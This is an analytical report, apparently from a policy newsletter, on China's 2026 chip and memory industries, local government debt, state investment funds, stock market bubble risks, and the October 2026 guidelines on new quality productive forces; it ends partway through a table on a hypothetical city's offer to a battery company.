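In AI chips, it is the design side that is crowded. IDC tracks 11 Chinese suppliers. In the first half of 2026, Huawei had 28% of the market, Alibaba's T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%, while the other Chinese companies together had about 17%. According to 钛媒体, about 15 companies compete for capacity on the same SMIC production line.

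More chip designers do not produce more chips when they all depend on one production line. They may produce better chips if their designs differ enough, but customers have to adapt their software to each new chip. This has become easier, and in October 2026 several Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to a new open model on the day of its release. The work still increases with each supplier a customer uses.

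For now, the shortage protects weak chip designers. An industry insider told 钛媒体 that ByteDance bought from the small company Iluvatar because Huawei could not deliver, Cambricon had only just resumed supply, and Iluvatar had chips in stock. Biren, another small designer, increased its revenue almost 21-fold in the first half of 2026. Investors can't tell from such growth which designers would keep their customers if Huawei could fill every order.

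Cash flow is a better warning sign. Designers pay for production in advance and then wait for their customers to pay. In the first half of the year, MetaX's operations used about 1.3 billion yuan of cash and Moore Threads' used about 2.1 billion, according to 未尽研究's *共享算力紧缺红利，本土芯片走向分化* (2026). Both outflows were larger than a year earlier, although a young company with fast-growing sales would show the same pattern.

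Local governments are also crowding into chips. The institute that found low-altitude flight in 257 city plans also found chips in 113, 赛格大道 reports. Some of these cities probably mean packaging, materials or a small design office. But the industry's main bottleneck is a single production line, so it is hard to see what 113 cities could contribute.

### Memory: from heavy losses to a boom

China's main DRAM maker is CXMT, in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. Its largest shareholders are two Hefei investment vehicles, which hold 19.21% and 10.38%, followed by the second Big Fund with 7.74% and Anhui's provincial investment group with 7.01%, according to 凤凰网's *长鑫科技前三季度营收2690亿元增738%，归母净利润1320亿元* (2026). Alibaba's cloud business holds 3.42%.

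CXMT (长鑫科技) lost 5.28 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025 and earned 132 billion in the same months of 2026, when its revenue was more than eight times as high. Its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) attributes this mainly to a worldwide shortage, as AI raised demand and the leading manufacturers reassigned their production. CXMT's gross margin in the third quarter was 89.5%, so it sold its chips for more than nine times what they cost to make.

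Such prices can fall quickly. Goldman expects world DRAM supply to fall short of demand by only 5.0% in 2026, 5.9% in 2027 and 3.9% in 2028, with slightly smaller gaps in flash memory, according to 华尔街见闻's *高盛：半导体五大关键辩论* (2026). CXMT had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter, and its newest process gets at least 50% more chips from each wafer than its predecessor. If CXMT's share of output is close to its share of revenue, moving all its production to the new process would add about 4.5% to world supply, nearly enough to close the 2026 gap without a new plant. Goldman's forecast probably already includes some of this increase, and CXMT's foreign rivals are also expanding.

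Some investors already see signs of a peak. CXMT's profit rose by only 3% from the second quarter to the third, while its inventories were 37% higher than at the end of 2025 (郑, 2026, *长鑫科技第三季度营收超千亿，但净利润环比仅增长3%*). The slowdown in profit is less serious than the 3% suggests, because that figure covers only the profit that belongs to CXMT's own shareholders. Total profit, including the part that belongs to outside investors in its subsidiaries, rose by 19%, as fast as revenue.

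CXMT's inventory was worth 39.2 billion yuan, equal to about nine months of its cost of sales at the third-quarter rate. That is surprisingly high during a shortage, even though the total includes materials and unfinished wafers, and a growing manufacturer needs more of both.

Yangtze Memory's share of the world flash memory market grew from 11% in the second quarter of 2025 to 14% a year later. The company is also moving into storage drives for servers, for which it needs its own control chips, software and customer service.

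CXMT shows how much a finding of "major losses" can depend on when it is made. An inspector examining Hefei's investment in September 2025 would have found a company losing billions of yuan in a market dominated by three foreign companies. A year later, the same investment looked brilliant. The earlier losses didn't prove that Hefei's officials had been reckless. Nor do the later profits prove that they judged well, since they could not have known that AI would cause a shortage.

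### Waste, or the price of security

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and it has since tightened the rules. China also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so SMIC has to expose each wafer several times with older ones. According to 钛媒体, this takes two to three times as long as at TSMC and raises the cost of a wafer by 40–50%. On cost alone, Chinese companies would do better to buy from TSMC.

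For the government, a chip plant can be worth having even if it never earns a normal return, because it helps secure national control over critical processes. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, describes a "near-frenzied" expansion and attributes it mainly to the need for this control.

Suppose a chip plant loses 1 billion yuan a year but would prevent 20 billion yuan a year in damage to the economy during a foreign embargo. The plant is worth its losses if the chance of an embargo in any given year is above 5%. If that plant can supply everything essential users need, a second plant making the same chip at the same annual loss is a waste of money because it prevents no further damage.

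By this test, the security argument is strongest for advanced AI chips, where foreign governments have cut off supply and domestic plants can't fill the gap. It is reasonable for memory, where three foreign companies still take 88% of DRAM revenue. It is weakest for another plant making common mature chips, which China already produces in large quantities. Commercial demand could still justify such a plant in 2026.

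A new plant also provides less security if it depends on foreign machines. Hsiao notes that the remaining gaps are in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced processes. Ten more factories with imported machines would raise output, but an embargo on spare parts could stop them all. The same money might buy more security if it went to equipment makers, although their progress is slower and harder for local officials to show off.

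The government seems to use its control over new plants for this purpose. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new capacity before they would approve it. The authorities had not published the rule and made exceptions for advanced production lines. The rule restricts the equipment a plant can use, regardless of whether customers need its output. No known public rule from 2025 or 2026 caps the number of chip plants or chip designers.

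Projects have continued to fail since 2023, for reasons other than the kind of fraud seen at Hongxin. In May 2023 the phone maker Oppo closed its chip design unit, Zeku, and Oppo's private owners bore the loss. The same year, a court in Huai'an, Jiangsu, took up the bankruptcy of 江苏时代芯存, which had a planned investment of 13 billion yuan and was developing phase-change memory, a technology that has never found a large market. Supply security was as good a reason to back this company as to back CXMT, and officials in Huai'an could not have known from the national targets which kind of memory would sell.

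## Local debt, state funds and the stock market, 2024 to 2026

A city that has backed a failed factory can cover the loss from its budget, borrow to cover it, or leave it in the accounts of a company the city owns. Falling land prices and tighter debt rules made all three harder between 2024 and 2026.

### Land sales and local budgets

Cities that sell factory sites cheaply have usually made up for it by selling housing sites at high prices. In the first ten months of 2026, land sales brought in 1.85 trillion yuan, 25.8% less than a year earlier, according to 央视新闻's *财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元* (2026). That is a drop of about 640 billion yuan. Local governments' ordinary revenue, most of it from taxes, rose by 2.9%, or about 300 billion yuan, which offset less than half of the drop.

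The Finance Ministry (财政部) forecast in *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026) that the local funds fed mainly by land sales would take in 5.26 trillion yuan in 2026, the same as in 2025. In the first ten months they took in 2.46 trillion. To meet the forecast, they would need about 2.8 trillion in November and December, compared with about 2.2 trillion in the same two months of 2025.

The central government has done better, with revenue up 7.5%, partly because it receives the stamp duty on share trading, which rose 54.1% to 251 billion yuan. The stock market boom therefore helps Beijing's budget much more directly than the budgets of cities that can't sell their land.

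Many eastern provinces cover more than 60% of their spending from their own revenue, while many places in the centre, west and north-east cover less than 30% (胡恒松, 2026, *十年化债复盘*). Beijing fills much of the gap with transfers, for which it budgeted 10.4 trillion yuan in 2026. But it tells counties to pay first for basic welfare, public wages and running government offices, so a failed factory is a low priority for that money.

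Suppose the city in the hypothetical battery project used to sell 4 billion yuan of land a year. If its sales fell at the national rate, it would lose about 1 billion yuan a year. Over two years, it would lose about as much as the 2 billion yuan it had put into the factory.

### Cheaper debt, but not less of it

Estimates of local debt differ mainly in what they include. "Hidden debt" is borrowing outside the official budget that a local government has promised, or is expected, to repay. Local government financing vehicles owe most of it, so the last two rows of the table overlap.

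| Debt at the end of 2025 | Trillion yuan | Who has to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Central government debt | 41.2 | The central government |
| Official local government debt | 54.8 | Local governments |
| Hidden debt, by the official count | 6.5 | Local governments, in practice |
| All interest-bearing debt of financing vehicles | About 70 | By law, mostly the companies themselves |

The first three rows add up to the 102.5 trillion yuan that the State Council reported as total government debt, according to Economic Daily's *政府债务管理重在平衡“用”与“度”* (2026). 胡恒松 cites the 70 trillion yuan figure from the data company Wind.

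In November 2024 the central government announced that local governments would issue 10 trillion yuan of official bonds by 2028 to replace hidden debt. In 2025 they issued 2 trillion, and the interest rate on the debt they replaced fell by more than 2.5 percentage points on average, according to 财政部. That saves about 50 billion yuan a year. At the same rate, the full 10 trillion would save 250 billion a year, far less than the 640 billion drop in land income. As 徐燕燕 (2026) notes in *城投“退平台”倒计时七个月*, the swap lowers the cost of the debt and gives local governments longer to repay it, but doesn't reduce the total. Official local government debt had grown to 60.65 trillion yuan by September 2026, partly because local governments were replacing hidden debt with official bonds.

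Officials report much faster progress with the financing vehicles. By September 2026 there were 92% fewer of them than in March 2023, and by June their commercial debt had fallen by 79% (陈益刊, 2026, *全国融资平台数量降了九成多，什么信号？*). But these figures are based on an official list, which every vehicle must leave by 30 June 2027. To leave, a company must clear its hidden debt, stop borrowing for the government, and either repay its other financial debt or get the consent of two-thirds of its creditors. With that consent, it can leave the list while still owing a great deal.

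That probably explains most of the 79%. An analyst at the rating agency S&P told 徐燕燕 that the vehicles' debt was still growing by about 4% a year, which could hardly be true if they had repaid four-fifths of it. The Chinese rating agency 联合资信 found in June 2026 that companies that had left the list still depended heavily on government subsidies.

Lenders have become more careful. By 25 November 2026, local government financing vehicles had repaid 515 billion yuan more in bonds that year than they had sold, compared with 50 billion in the same period of 2025. They have turned to banks, which now provide more than half of their borrowing, up from 30–40%. One bond investor told 徐燕燕 that many smaller banks now assess a vehicle by looking first at its region's industrial clusters and private manufacturers. This gives mayors another reason to want a fashionable industry, since it may help their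 city borrow.

In the battery project, the city's financing vehicle borrowed 800 million yuan to build the factory hall. The city could not use the swap to refinance that loan, because the swap is for old hidden debt and the government forbids new hidden debt. If the hall stands empty, the vehicle has to find the money for repayment itself. If it can't, the city can either let it default, which would make borrowing more expensive for the city's other companies, or quietly promise to help, which would break the rules on hidden debt. The city can postpone this choice for as long as a bank agrees to roll over the loan.

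### Guizhou

Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, has large debts and many data centres. Guizhou, Jiangsu and Yunnan were among the provinces with the largest allocations of debt-relief bonds, according to a broker's note summarised in 中财网's *政府债务破百亿万亿 显性化提速利好专项债基建链* (2026). A large allocation shows only that a province had a lot of debt to replace. The same amount of debt is a much heavier burden for Guizhou than for Jiangsu, which is among the richest provinces and has an economy about six times the size of Guizhou's.

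More than half of the racks in western data centres were empty in 2022, but no reliable figure exists for Guizhou alone. The effect on Guizhou's budget also depends on who owns the buildings. A technology company that built a data centre with its own money bears most of the loss if the building stands empty, but a county has to support an empty one that belongs to its financing vehicle.

The idle 1,000-card centre described earlier cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. If a county in Guizhou owned a similar centre, it would need the interest saved on 1.2 billion yuan of swapped debt to cover the running costs, less whatever the few customers paid. The county could save most of this money by switching the centre off, but its officials would have to admit that the investment had failed.

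Data centres may still be a reasonable choice for Guizhou, because few other industries would locate there. Cities that are short of money have stronger reasons to look for new sources of tax. Public revenue in the west grew by 4.3% in the first ten months of 2026, faster than in any other region, according to 第一财经's *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据* (2026). But a poor county has less money than Shanghai or Suzhou to cover losses from failed projects.

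### Government investment funds

For a city short of land revenue, an investment fund is an attractive way to support a company, because the city gets shares that it may later sell at a profit. By the end of 2024, such funds had a combined fundraising target of 12.84 trillion yuan, including money from banks, state companies and private investors, according to China Policy's *Beijing is talking about the real economy again*. The research firm Zero2IPO counted about 2,200 funds, to which investors had committed about 7.7 trillion yuan.

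胡恒松 reports that local governments have begun to put borrowed money into investment funds. The money comes from special bonds, which they issue for projects that are meant to earn enough to repay the debt. The bonds fall due on a fixed date, but a start-up that a fund invests in may go bankrupt after three years or take fifteen to earn anything.

Cities often require funds that take their money to invest locally. For example, a city may put 100 million yuan into a privately managed fund and require the fund to invest 150 million in local companies. If there aren't enough good ones, the manager can ask a promising company from elsewhere to open a branch in the city. After raising money from five such funds, the company may have five small plants where one large plant would have been cheaper. The funding terms then cause duplication even if no two companies make the same product.

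Many Chinese investment contracts also contain a buy-back clause. Suppose a state fund pays 100 million yuan for shares in a chip designer, and the founders promise to buy them back with 8% annual interest if the company has not gone public within five years. They would then owe 147 million yuan. The clause protects taxpayers when the company has missed the deadline but is doing well enough to pay. If the product has failed, the company has no money, and the fund can pursue the founders only if they gave a personal guarantee. Founders who could lose their homes over an honest failure will prefer a safer product, which defeats much of the purpose of a technology fund.

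In January 2025 the State Council's General Office issued guidance on these funds. Liu describes it as a shift from proliferation and local duplication towards clearer purposes, professional management and more coordination between levels of government. The office told local governments not to set up funds to attract investment, and strictly limited new funds in counties. It also encouraged local governments to lower or drop the local-investment requirement, but did not forbid the requirement.

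The rule on the purpose of investments is hard to enforce. A city can say it bought shares in a battery company because it believed in the technology, and a month later the company can decide, apparently on its own, to build there. An inspector would need a document or a witness linking the two decisions.

In January 2026 the NDRC and three other ministries added trial rules on where the funds may invest. The rules keep public money out of industries that the national catalogue restricts or is phasing out. They do little to prevent crowding in robots or AI chips, because the state encourages those industries.

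The State Council issued further guidelines on 5 June 2026, this time covering all private investment funds. Trivium China's *Beijing moves to rein in local government investment funds* (2026) describes local government funds as a particular focus. The guidelines impose stricter budgeting and performance management on state-backed funds, according to Caixin Global (2026). Regulators will also build a monitoring platform shared by several agencies and watch government-backed funds more closely, according to RTHK's *Beijing strengthens oversight of private fund sector* (2026). Since 2023 they have struck more than 5,000 private fund managers off the register, largely to tackle fraud and other misconduct, but registered funds can still invest in sectors already crowded with similar companies, such as robotics.

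The central government also has a national venture capital fund, which began work in December 2025 with 100 billion yuan raised from special Treasury bonds, Liu writes. This is less than 1% of the local and central funds' combined target, so the new fund can't replace them, although local funds may follow its investments.

### Venture money needs the stock market

Private equity and venture capital funds held 15.33 trillion yuan in April 2026, according to *普惠生根处 耐心成林时* (王鹤静 and colleagues, 2026). Many government funds are registered in the same category, so this total overlaps with the total for government funds. From 2021 to 2025 the funds paid out 2.87 trillion yuan to their investors, an average of about 570 billion a year, and at that rate returning the amount held in April 2026 would take more than 25 years.

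Most investors can't wait that long, and they usually get their money out by selling their shares once the company lists. This favours companies close to listing, because a fund that buys shortly before then has less time to wait and a better idea of the price it will get. Mo Wangui, of the central bank's research institute, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* in May 2026 that investors crowded into companies at a late stage and pushed up their valuations, while young companies were short of money, according to China Policy.

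Investors in technology companies could readily exit through the stock market in 2026. Between October 2025 and September 2026, 88 companies, nearly nine in ten of them high-tech, went public in Shanghai and Shenzhen and raised 247.2 billion yuan, according to the State Council's *国务院关于金融工作情况的报告* (2026). Companies that were already listed raised another 776.9 billion yuan. By June, technology companies made up more than 30% of the market's total value, according to Wu Qing, chairman of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), in Xinhua's *Tech sector accounts for over 30 pct of A-share market cap* (2026).

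In December 2025 the AI chip designer Moore Threads closed its first day of trading at more than five times its issue price, and its rival MetaX at almost eight times. Both companies were losing money. Such a jump can mean that buyers paid too much or that the company sold its shares too cheaply.

### The regulator's warning to fund managers

On 6 June 2026, the day after the new guidelines came out, Wu spoke to the fund managers' association. According to 昝秀丽 (2026) in the *China Securities Journal*, he told managers to stop "betting on sectors" (赌押赛道), straying from a fund's stated style and launching funds when prices are high, and not to go back to chasing size and quick money. He did not name AI or chips.

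An example shows why regulators dislike funds that grow at the top of the market. A fund starts with 1 billion yuan and doubles in a year. Its record attracts 8 billion from new investors, so it holds 10 billion. The next year, the shares it holds fall by 40%, leaving 6 billion. The fund can truthfully advertise a gain of 20% over two years, but its investors have put in 9 billion yuan and lost 3 billion of it. The manager has earned fees on a much larger fund.

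Some real funds had records that could attract such money. 张舒琳 (2026), in *揭秘公募江湖实力派*, describes a rally concentrated in computing and in optical modules, the parts that carry data between servers as light. One fund with large holdings in optical modules gained more than 390% in the year to 12 June, which brought its ten-year average return to 25.1% a year. Over the first nine of those years, it averaged only about 7.5%. Its manager trained as a microelectronics engineer and may well understand the industry better than most, but he also suffered heavy losses in 2023.

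Wu also wanted managers to take more of another kind of risk. In the same speech he asked funds to do more for new quality productive forces, and on 17 June he announced that companies developing large AI models could list on Shanghai's technology board before making a profit. China Daily's *Greater support for emerging tech* (2026) reports that he also promised support for listings in embodied AI, quantum technology and biomanufacturing. A fund manager could reasonably find the two messages confusing, though they are compatible if Wu meant that young companies should get money but savers should not all buy in at once at any price. Each new listing still gives managers another way to bet on a popular sector.

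### Is there a bubble in AI and chip shares?

High share prices alone don't prove that there is a bubble, since earnings may grow enough to justify them. Suppose a chip designer with no profit has a market value of 200 billion yuan. To give investors a return of 8% a year, it would have to be worth about 294 billion yuan in five years. If the market then values it at 25 times annual profit, it would need to earn nearly 12 billion yuan a year. Buyers who can explain where that profit would come from are taking a risk, while those who only expect somebody else to pay 400 billion yuan next year are taking part in a bubble.

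Some evidence does suggest speculation. In September 2025 investors' borrowing to buy shares passed its 2015 bubble peak, according to China Policy, but the market has also grown since 2015, so this debt may be smaller relative to the value of shares. Tax on sales of restricted shares, which founders and other early holders must keep for a time after a listing, rose by 96.2% in the first five months of 2026, according to *三因素推动前5月个税收入较快增长* (熊, 2026). The increase shows that these holders were taking much larger gains, but not that they were rushing to sell, because higher share prices raise the tax even if nobody sells more shares.

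Profits in parts of the industry are real, however. Corporate income tax revenue rose by 5.9% in the first ten months of 2026, helped by demand for AI computing and advanced memory and by fast-growing profits in electronics, according to 第一财经. CXMT's profit of 132 billion yuan in nine months would justify a very high share price if it lasted. But memory prices rise and fall sharply, so a share that looks cheap compared with a boom year's profits can still turn out to be expensive.

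Prices became less steady in the summer. On 20 July investors told Wu that the market had recently seen "relatively large volatility", which they blamed partly on risks from abroad, according to a translated account from the CSRC (2026). The account gives no figures. The investors still expected the market to keep rising in the long run. Growth in stamp duty slowed during the year but was still above 50% after ten months, so trading had not collapsed. This evidence does not show the large and lasting fall that would follow a burst bubble.

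The case for a bubble is therefore strongest for the loss-making chip designers and AI developers, whose share prices depend almost entirely on profits they have yet to earn. It is weaker for makers of memory and optical modules, which are already selling as much as they can make. The risk for their investors is mainly in assuming that the shortage is permanent.

### Who bears the losses

A fall in share prices can ruin private investors without costing the state much, and a city can lose billions on a company that was never listed. Suppose a city's fund buys a stake in a start-up for 1 billion yuan. The company goes public and the stake rises to 10 billion yuan, but then the shares fall by 60%. Someone who put their savings into the shares at the peak has lost 60% of them, while the city still holds 4 billion yuan in shares, four times what it paid. If the city had sold at the peak, it would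 have made 9 billion yuan, and private buyers would have borne the whole fall.

The accountability sentence in the Guidelines mainly concerns officials. The authorities could use it to pursue whoever approved the 1 billion if the start-up had collapsed before listing, but hardly anyone for the savings lost in the market. Securities law covers fraud and false accounts, but gives no claim to investors who simply paid too much.

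Public and private losses do overlap. State-owned banks lend to the factories, and state funds still hold large stakes in many listed chipmakers. In November 2026 the State Council also promised to back Central Huijin, a state-owned investment company, in acting much like a market stabilisation fund, according to 第一财经's news service. If Huijin buys shares at inflated prices to stop a fall, the state takes on part of private investors' losses.

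A state fund's purchase, such as Hefei's stake in CXMT, can look skilful or reckless depending on when inspectors examine it. State funds that need to recover their money benefit from the high share prices that Wu warned fund managers about.

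## What the October 2026 guidelines say and what they forbid

The Guidelines came out while technology shares were booming and many cities were short of money, and most of the text is about supporting technology further. Xinhua published the full Chinese text as *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026). The first of its seven parts lists general principles and repeats Xi's "core marker", a large rise in total factor productivity. The next five parts contain the 19 measures. Measures 1 to 5 cover research and its practical use, 6 to 10 old and new industries, 11 to 13 energy and the environment, 14 to 17 markets, finance and foreign ties, and 18 and 19 skilled workers.

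The seventh part is a single paragraph on implementation. Two of its sentences contain the warnings, the ban and the threat to hold people responsible. They total about 130 Chinese characters, roughly 3% of the text. Measure 6, on traditional industries, is about three times as long as those two sentences.

Chinese newspapers call these sentences the "three cannots and one strict prohibition". People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, devoted a separate article to them on 12 October, *如何理解“三个不能、一个严禁”* (2026).

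### The warnings, phrase by phrase

The first sentence opens with the principle of building the new before discarding the old. Three clauses follow, each beginning with 不能 ("cannot" or "must not").

The first clause contains three phrases. 脱实向虚 means leaving the real economy for an unreal one, and officials usually apply it to money that moves out of production into finance or speculation. A city fund would fit if it bought existing shares in a robot maker only to resell them at a higher price. The phrase fits an idle computing centre less clearly, because the building and the chips are real. 贪大求全 means wanting everything to be big and complete, as Hongxin did when it planned a single plant to make every chip from 90 to 7 nanometres. 搞泡沫化 means creating bubbles, so it refers to people who inflate a bubble rather than savers who buy into it too late.

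In the second clause, the leadership rules out 产业空心化, the hollowing-out of industry, which happens when factories close or move away and nothing replaces them. It also rules out 产业断层, a "fault" or break between old industries and new ones. If a town closes a steel mill with 5,000 workers in 2027 to make room for a battery plant that will employ 2,000 people from 2030, it has neither employer for three years, and 3,000 people still need other work after the plant opens.

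The third clause is about blindly pursuing the new (盲目求新) and attending to one thing while losing another (顾此失彼). Like the two phrases in the second clause, these mainly concern damage to existing industries. That makes four of the seven phrases, while only one is about bubbles. A mayor could follow much of the sentence by spending more on the local steelworks, which would not reduce overcapacity in steel.

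The second sentence requires leading officials at all levels to find a path that suits local conditions and to hold a "correct view of political performance", the Party's phrase for judging officials by lasting results rather than showy projects. Officials may not use the development of new quality productive forces as a pretext for 违规滥用政策, misusing policies in breach of the rules. On the ordinary reading, an official violates this ban only by breaking some existing rule, so it would not cover a legal subsidy for a factory with no prospect of success.

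Such a subsidy could still fall under the last clause, which covers responsibility for major losses from rushes, blind investment "and the like" (等), an open-ended list. One official can invest blindly, but a rush needs many participants. In the example of the ten invented cities, the first mayor to build a plant was not joining a rush, but nine others then copied the project and all ten plants lost money. The clause does not specify whether the first mayor is as responsible as the tenth, who could have known about the other nine plants before starting.

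The two sentences don't specify an industry, a penalty, a deadline or a quota for factories or projects, and they don't define "policies" or "major losses". Officials can't tell from the text whether investigators will measure losses in yuan or as a share of a budget, even though a loss of 100 million yuan is small for Shanghai and severe for a poor county. Later in the paragraph, the leadership assigns planning, coordination, monitoring and evaluation to the NDRC and the office of the Party's finance and economics commission, but it doesn't name a body to investigate losses.

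The rest of the Guidelines doesn't fill these gaps. The nearest thing to a numerical target is the name of a programme to add 50 million tonnes of grain capacity. The text doesn't mention chips by name, although "new-generation information technology" normally includes them. Several measures mention AI, but only to promote it, use it in research or keep it safe. The text therefore provides no direct evidence that the drafters had an AI or chip bubble in mind.

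### What changed in English

Most foreign readers learned of these sentences through Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). The state-run Global Times published another English account the same day, *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces* (Tao and Ma, 2026). Both are summaries, so some omissions are to be expected.

| Chinese | Close translation | Reuters | Tao and Ma |
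|---|---|---|---|
| 脱实向虚 | Leaving the real economy for an unreal one | "prioritise the real economy" | Not separately translated |
| 贪大求全 | Wanting everything big and complete | "excessive expansion" | "speculative expansion" |
| 搞泡沫化 | Creating bubbles | "avoid bubbles" | Not separately translated |
| 产业空心化 | Hollowing-out of industry | "industrial hollowing-out" | "industrial hollowing-out" |
| 产业断层 | A break between old and new industries | Omitted | Omitted |
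| 盲目求新 | Blindly pursuing the new | Omitted | "blindly pursuing new industries" |
| 顾此失彼 | Attending to one thing and losing another | Omitted | Omitted |
| 违规滥用政策 | Misusing policies in breach of the rules | "illegal or improper abuse of policies" | "improper use of policies" |
| 一哄而上 | Rushing in all at once | "swarm-like" rushes | "investment stampedes" |

Tao and Ma's account of the warnings does not use the word "bubble". Reuters put the word in its headline and left out most of the material on older industries. Its readers would think the leadership mainly feared too much investment in technology, but the Chinese sentence gives at least as much space to the fear that new industries will crowd out old ones.

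Reuters also wrote that the rushes were "into high-tech sectors". Nothing in the two Chinese sentences corresponds to that phrase, but it is a fair inference because the whole document is about technology. The headline is more misleading because it places "tech bubbles" beside "AI risks". The passage on AI risks in measure 10 is about keeping the technology safe and under control, not about how much money goes into it.

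The translation of 违规 in the ban matters for enforcement. The term is wider than "illegal", because it also covers breaches of Party rules and ministry notices that are not law, but narrower than "improper", which could include any unwise decision.

The two accounts also differ on who is responsible. Reuters wrote that "officials" would answer for major losses. The Chinese clause refers only to whoever or whatever caused the losses, and Tao and Ma keep this ambiguity by writing of "cases". Officials are probably the main target, as Reuters suggests, because the sentence begins with leading officials. But the wording could also cover a banker or the head of a state company.

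### The measures that call for more investment

Much of the money that could cause a rush to invest would come from policies the same document supports. In measure 6, the leadership promises more funding and tax relief for manufacturers that modernise, along with large-scale replacement of equipment. It names eight industries it wants to strengthen in the world market: mining, metallurgy, chemicals, light industry, textiles, machinery, shipbuilding and construction. This addresses the concern that older industries will be neglected. But new machines often produce more than the ones they replace, so the programme could add capacity in industries that already have too much.

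Measure 7 is about building "emerging pillar industries" in eight fields, including new energy, robots, aerospace and new-generation information technology. Local clusters are to be distinctive and complement one another, and companies are to avoid involution-style competition. Officials are to promote the "healthy and orderly" development of the low-altitude economy and commercial space flight once safety is assured. This is the closest the measures come to a caution about a particular new industry, and even this caution is mainly about safety.

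Measure 8 lists the same six fields for future industries as the national five-year plan. It also promises to set up a mechanism for increasing investment and sharing risk, and calls for guiding private capital to keep investing more. It doesn't specify who will share the risk or in what proportion.

Measure 10 is devoted to AI and calls for wider use of AI phones, AI computers, smart cars and humanoid robots. Less than a year earlier, the NDRC had warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. The measure also calls for a stronger supply of computing power. Officials are to site AI testing bases according to local conditions, but the measure doesn't set the same requirement for computing centres. Measure 9 does call for better siting and operation of national data infrastructure and a nationwide computing network, which could help with idle centres if planners enforce it.

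In measure 16, the leadership calls for government investment funds to play a bigger guiding role and for more "patient capital", money whose owners will wait many years for a return. It wants investors to back small companies early and keep their money in for a long time. It also supports bank loans, bonds, insurance and stock market listings for technology companies.

Early investment and strict responsibility for losses are hard to combine. Suppose a city fund puts 50 million yuan into each of 20 start-ups. Twelve fail completely, six return what the fund paid, and two return ten times as much. The fund has turned 1 billion yuan into 1.3 billion, despite losing 600 million on the failures. Inspectors could apply the phrase "major losses" to the fund as a whole, which made a profit of 300 million, or to each company, which would give 12 total losses. If managers expect to be judged on each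 company, they will avoid the small, young companies that they are supposed to support under measure 16.

The two halves of the document are compatible in principle. The leadership may want more investment in total but in fewer places, with each province choosing what it does best. The document calls for treating the whole country as "one chessboard", but it doesn't assign industries to provinces. A mayor who wants a robot factory can find support for it in measures 7, 8, 10 and 16.

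### How the NDRC explained the text

On the day of publication, an unnamed NDRC official gave Xinhua three reasons for issuing the Guidelines now: to turn Xi's remarks into a plan of action, to guide the country's development during the 2026–2030 plan, and to deal with problems that were starting to appear. The official said that some people neglected traditional industries because they thought new quality productive forces meant only emerging and future ones, and that some places had chosen the same industries as everyone else.

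In a longer version of the interview in the Beijing News, the official cited another problem, that some officials pursued growth and neglected reform. The official was also blunter about duplicated construction, saying it must never be allowed to cause a huge waste of resources.

The Chinese term for the problems, 苗头性问题, understates how established they were, because it suggests seedlings that have just come up. Xi had warned of rushes and bubbles in March 2024, two and a half years before the guidelines, and low-altitude flight was in 257 city plans by 2026.

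The official presented the Guidelines' four principles as corrections to planning and investment that ignore reality, rushes into new industries, neglect of older ones, and growth without reform. The principles are to let innovation lead, to treat reform as essential, to suit local conditions, and to build the new before discarding the old. In the longer version, the official linked bubbles specifically to the third principle, saying that the country can avoid both rushes and bubbles if each place works from what it has. For the NDRC, then, a bubble mainly means too many similar projects, regardless of share prices.

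The official also said that governments should improve the business environment, correct market failures and keep competition orderly. The official said they must not use the slogan to attract investment in harmful ways, launch projects by blindly following trends, or "burn money" recklessly.

These examples cover more than the ban does. Harmful investment attraction usually involves breaking a rule, but a city can follow a trend or waste money without breaking one. An interview with an unnamed official can't broaden the scope of a joint decision of the Central Committee and the State Council, but it indicates what the NDRC will look for when it monitors the results.

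In the Beijing News, the official's answer on AI was entirely positive about investment. The official described AI as a strategic technology and a core support for the new productive forces, and said China should use its large market and complete range of industries to apply it. The official also called for coordinated construction of computing facilities and for safety rules. The answer did not mention idle computing centres or a surplus of AI companies. If the NDRC saw AI as the main bubble, this would have been an obvious place to mention it.

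### The rules behind the ban

The ban covers misuse "in breach of the rules", so its force depends largely on rules that predate October 2026. 郭 reports that the NDRC's Ren Zhongbao confirmed this on 20 October by telling local governments to meet the requirements of the unified national market and respect the red lines against involution-style competition and harmful investment attraction.

The most important of these rules are the State Council's Fair Competition Review Regulations, which took effect on 1 August 2024. Unlike the Guidelines, they are binding. Before an authority adopts a policy that affects companies, the regulations require a check on whether it restricts competition. The policy may not include tax breaks for particular companies, selective subsidies, or favourable access to land and other resources, unless a law, a national regulation or the State Council allows them.

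The regulations make exceptions for policies that restrict competition but protect national security, promote technological progress, or serve a public interest such as saving energy. An authority adopting such a policy must have no alternative that would harm competition less, and it must set an end date or a condition for ending the policy.

In 2025 the national market regulator issued more detailed rules. They extend the review to agreements and memoranda that a government signs with a company, which contain many of the most generous promises. They also forbid governments to reward a company for moving its registration or tax payments to their area. A city can't avoid the ban on tax breaks by refunding tax to a chosen company as a "reward".

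"Harmful investment attraction" (恶性招商引资) is a looser term that officials use when cities outbid one another with illegal or ruinously generous offers. In a January 2025 guide to the unified market, the NDRC told localities not to exceed national limits on incentives in taxes, land, prices and other areas. The government has promised to speed up work on national lists of permitted and forbidden incentives, which would make it easier to distinguish harmful offers from aggressive but acceptable ones.

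The weakest point is that the reviewers lack independence. A department normally reviews its own policies. If the city government will issue the policy, the city's market regulator reviews it together with the department that drafted it. That regulator depends on the same city for its budget and senior appointments, so it would find it hard to reject a project the mayor favours. Companies and individuals can complain to the market regulator, but a rival can't complain about a confidential contract until it learns that the contract exists.

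### One offer under these rules

The hypothetical battery project described earlier shows what the ban can cover. Suppose the city also promises to refund its share of the company's value-added tax, and that the hall would normally rent for 40 million yuan a year.

| Part of the offer | Benefit to the company, million yuan | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| A site for 200 million below its value | 200 | No, if the city reserves the discount for this company. Yes, if other companies can bid and the price stays above the national minimum |
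| A grant when production starts | 200 | No, if only this company can get it. Usually yes, under a published scheme with reasonable conditions that other companies can meet |
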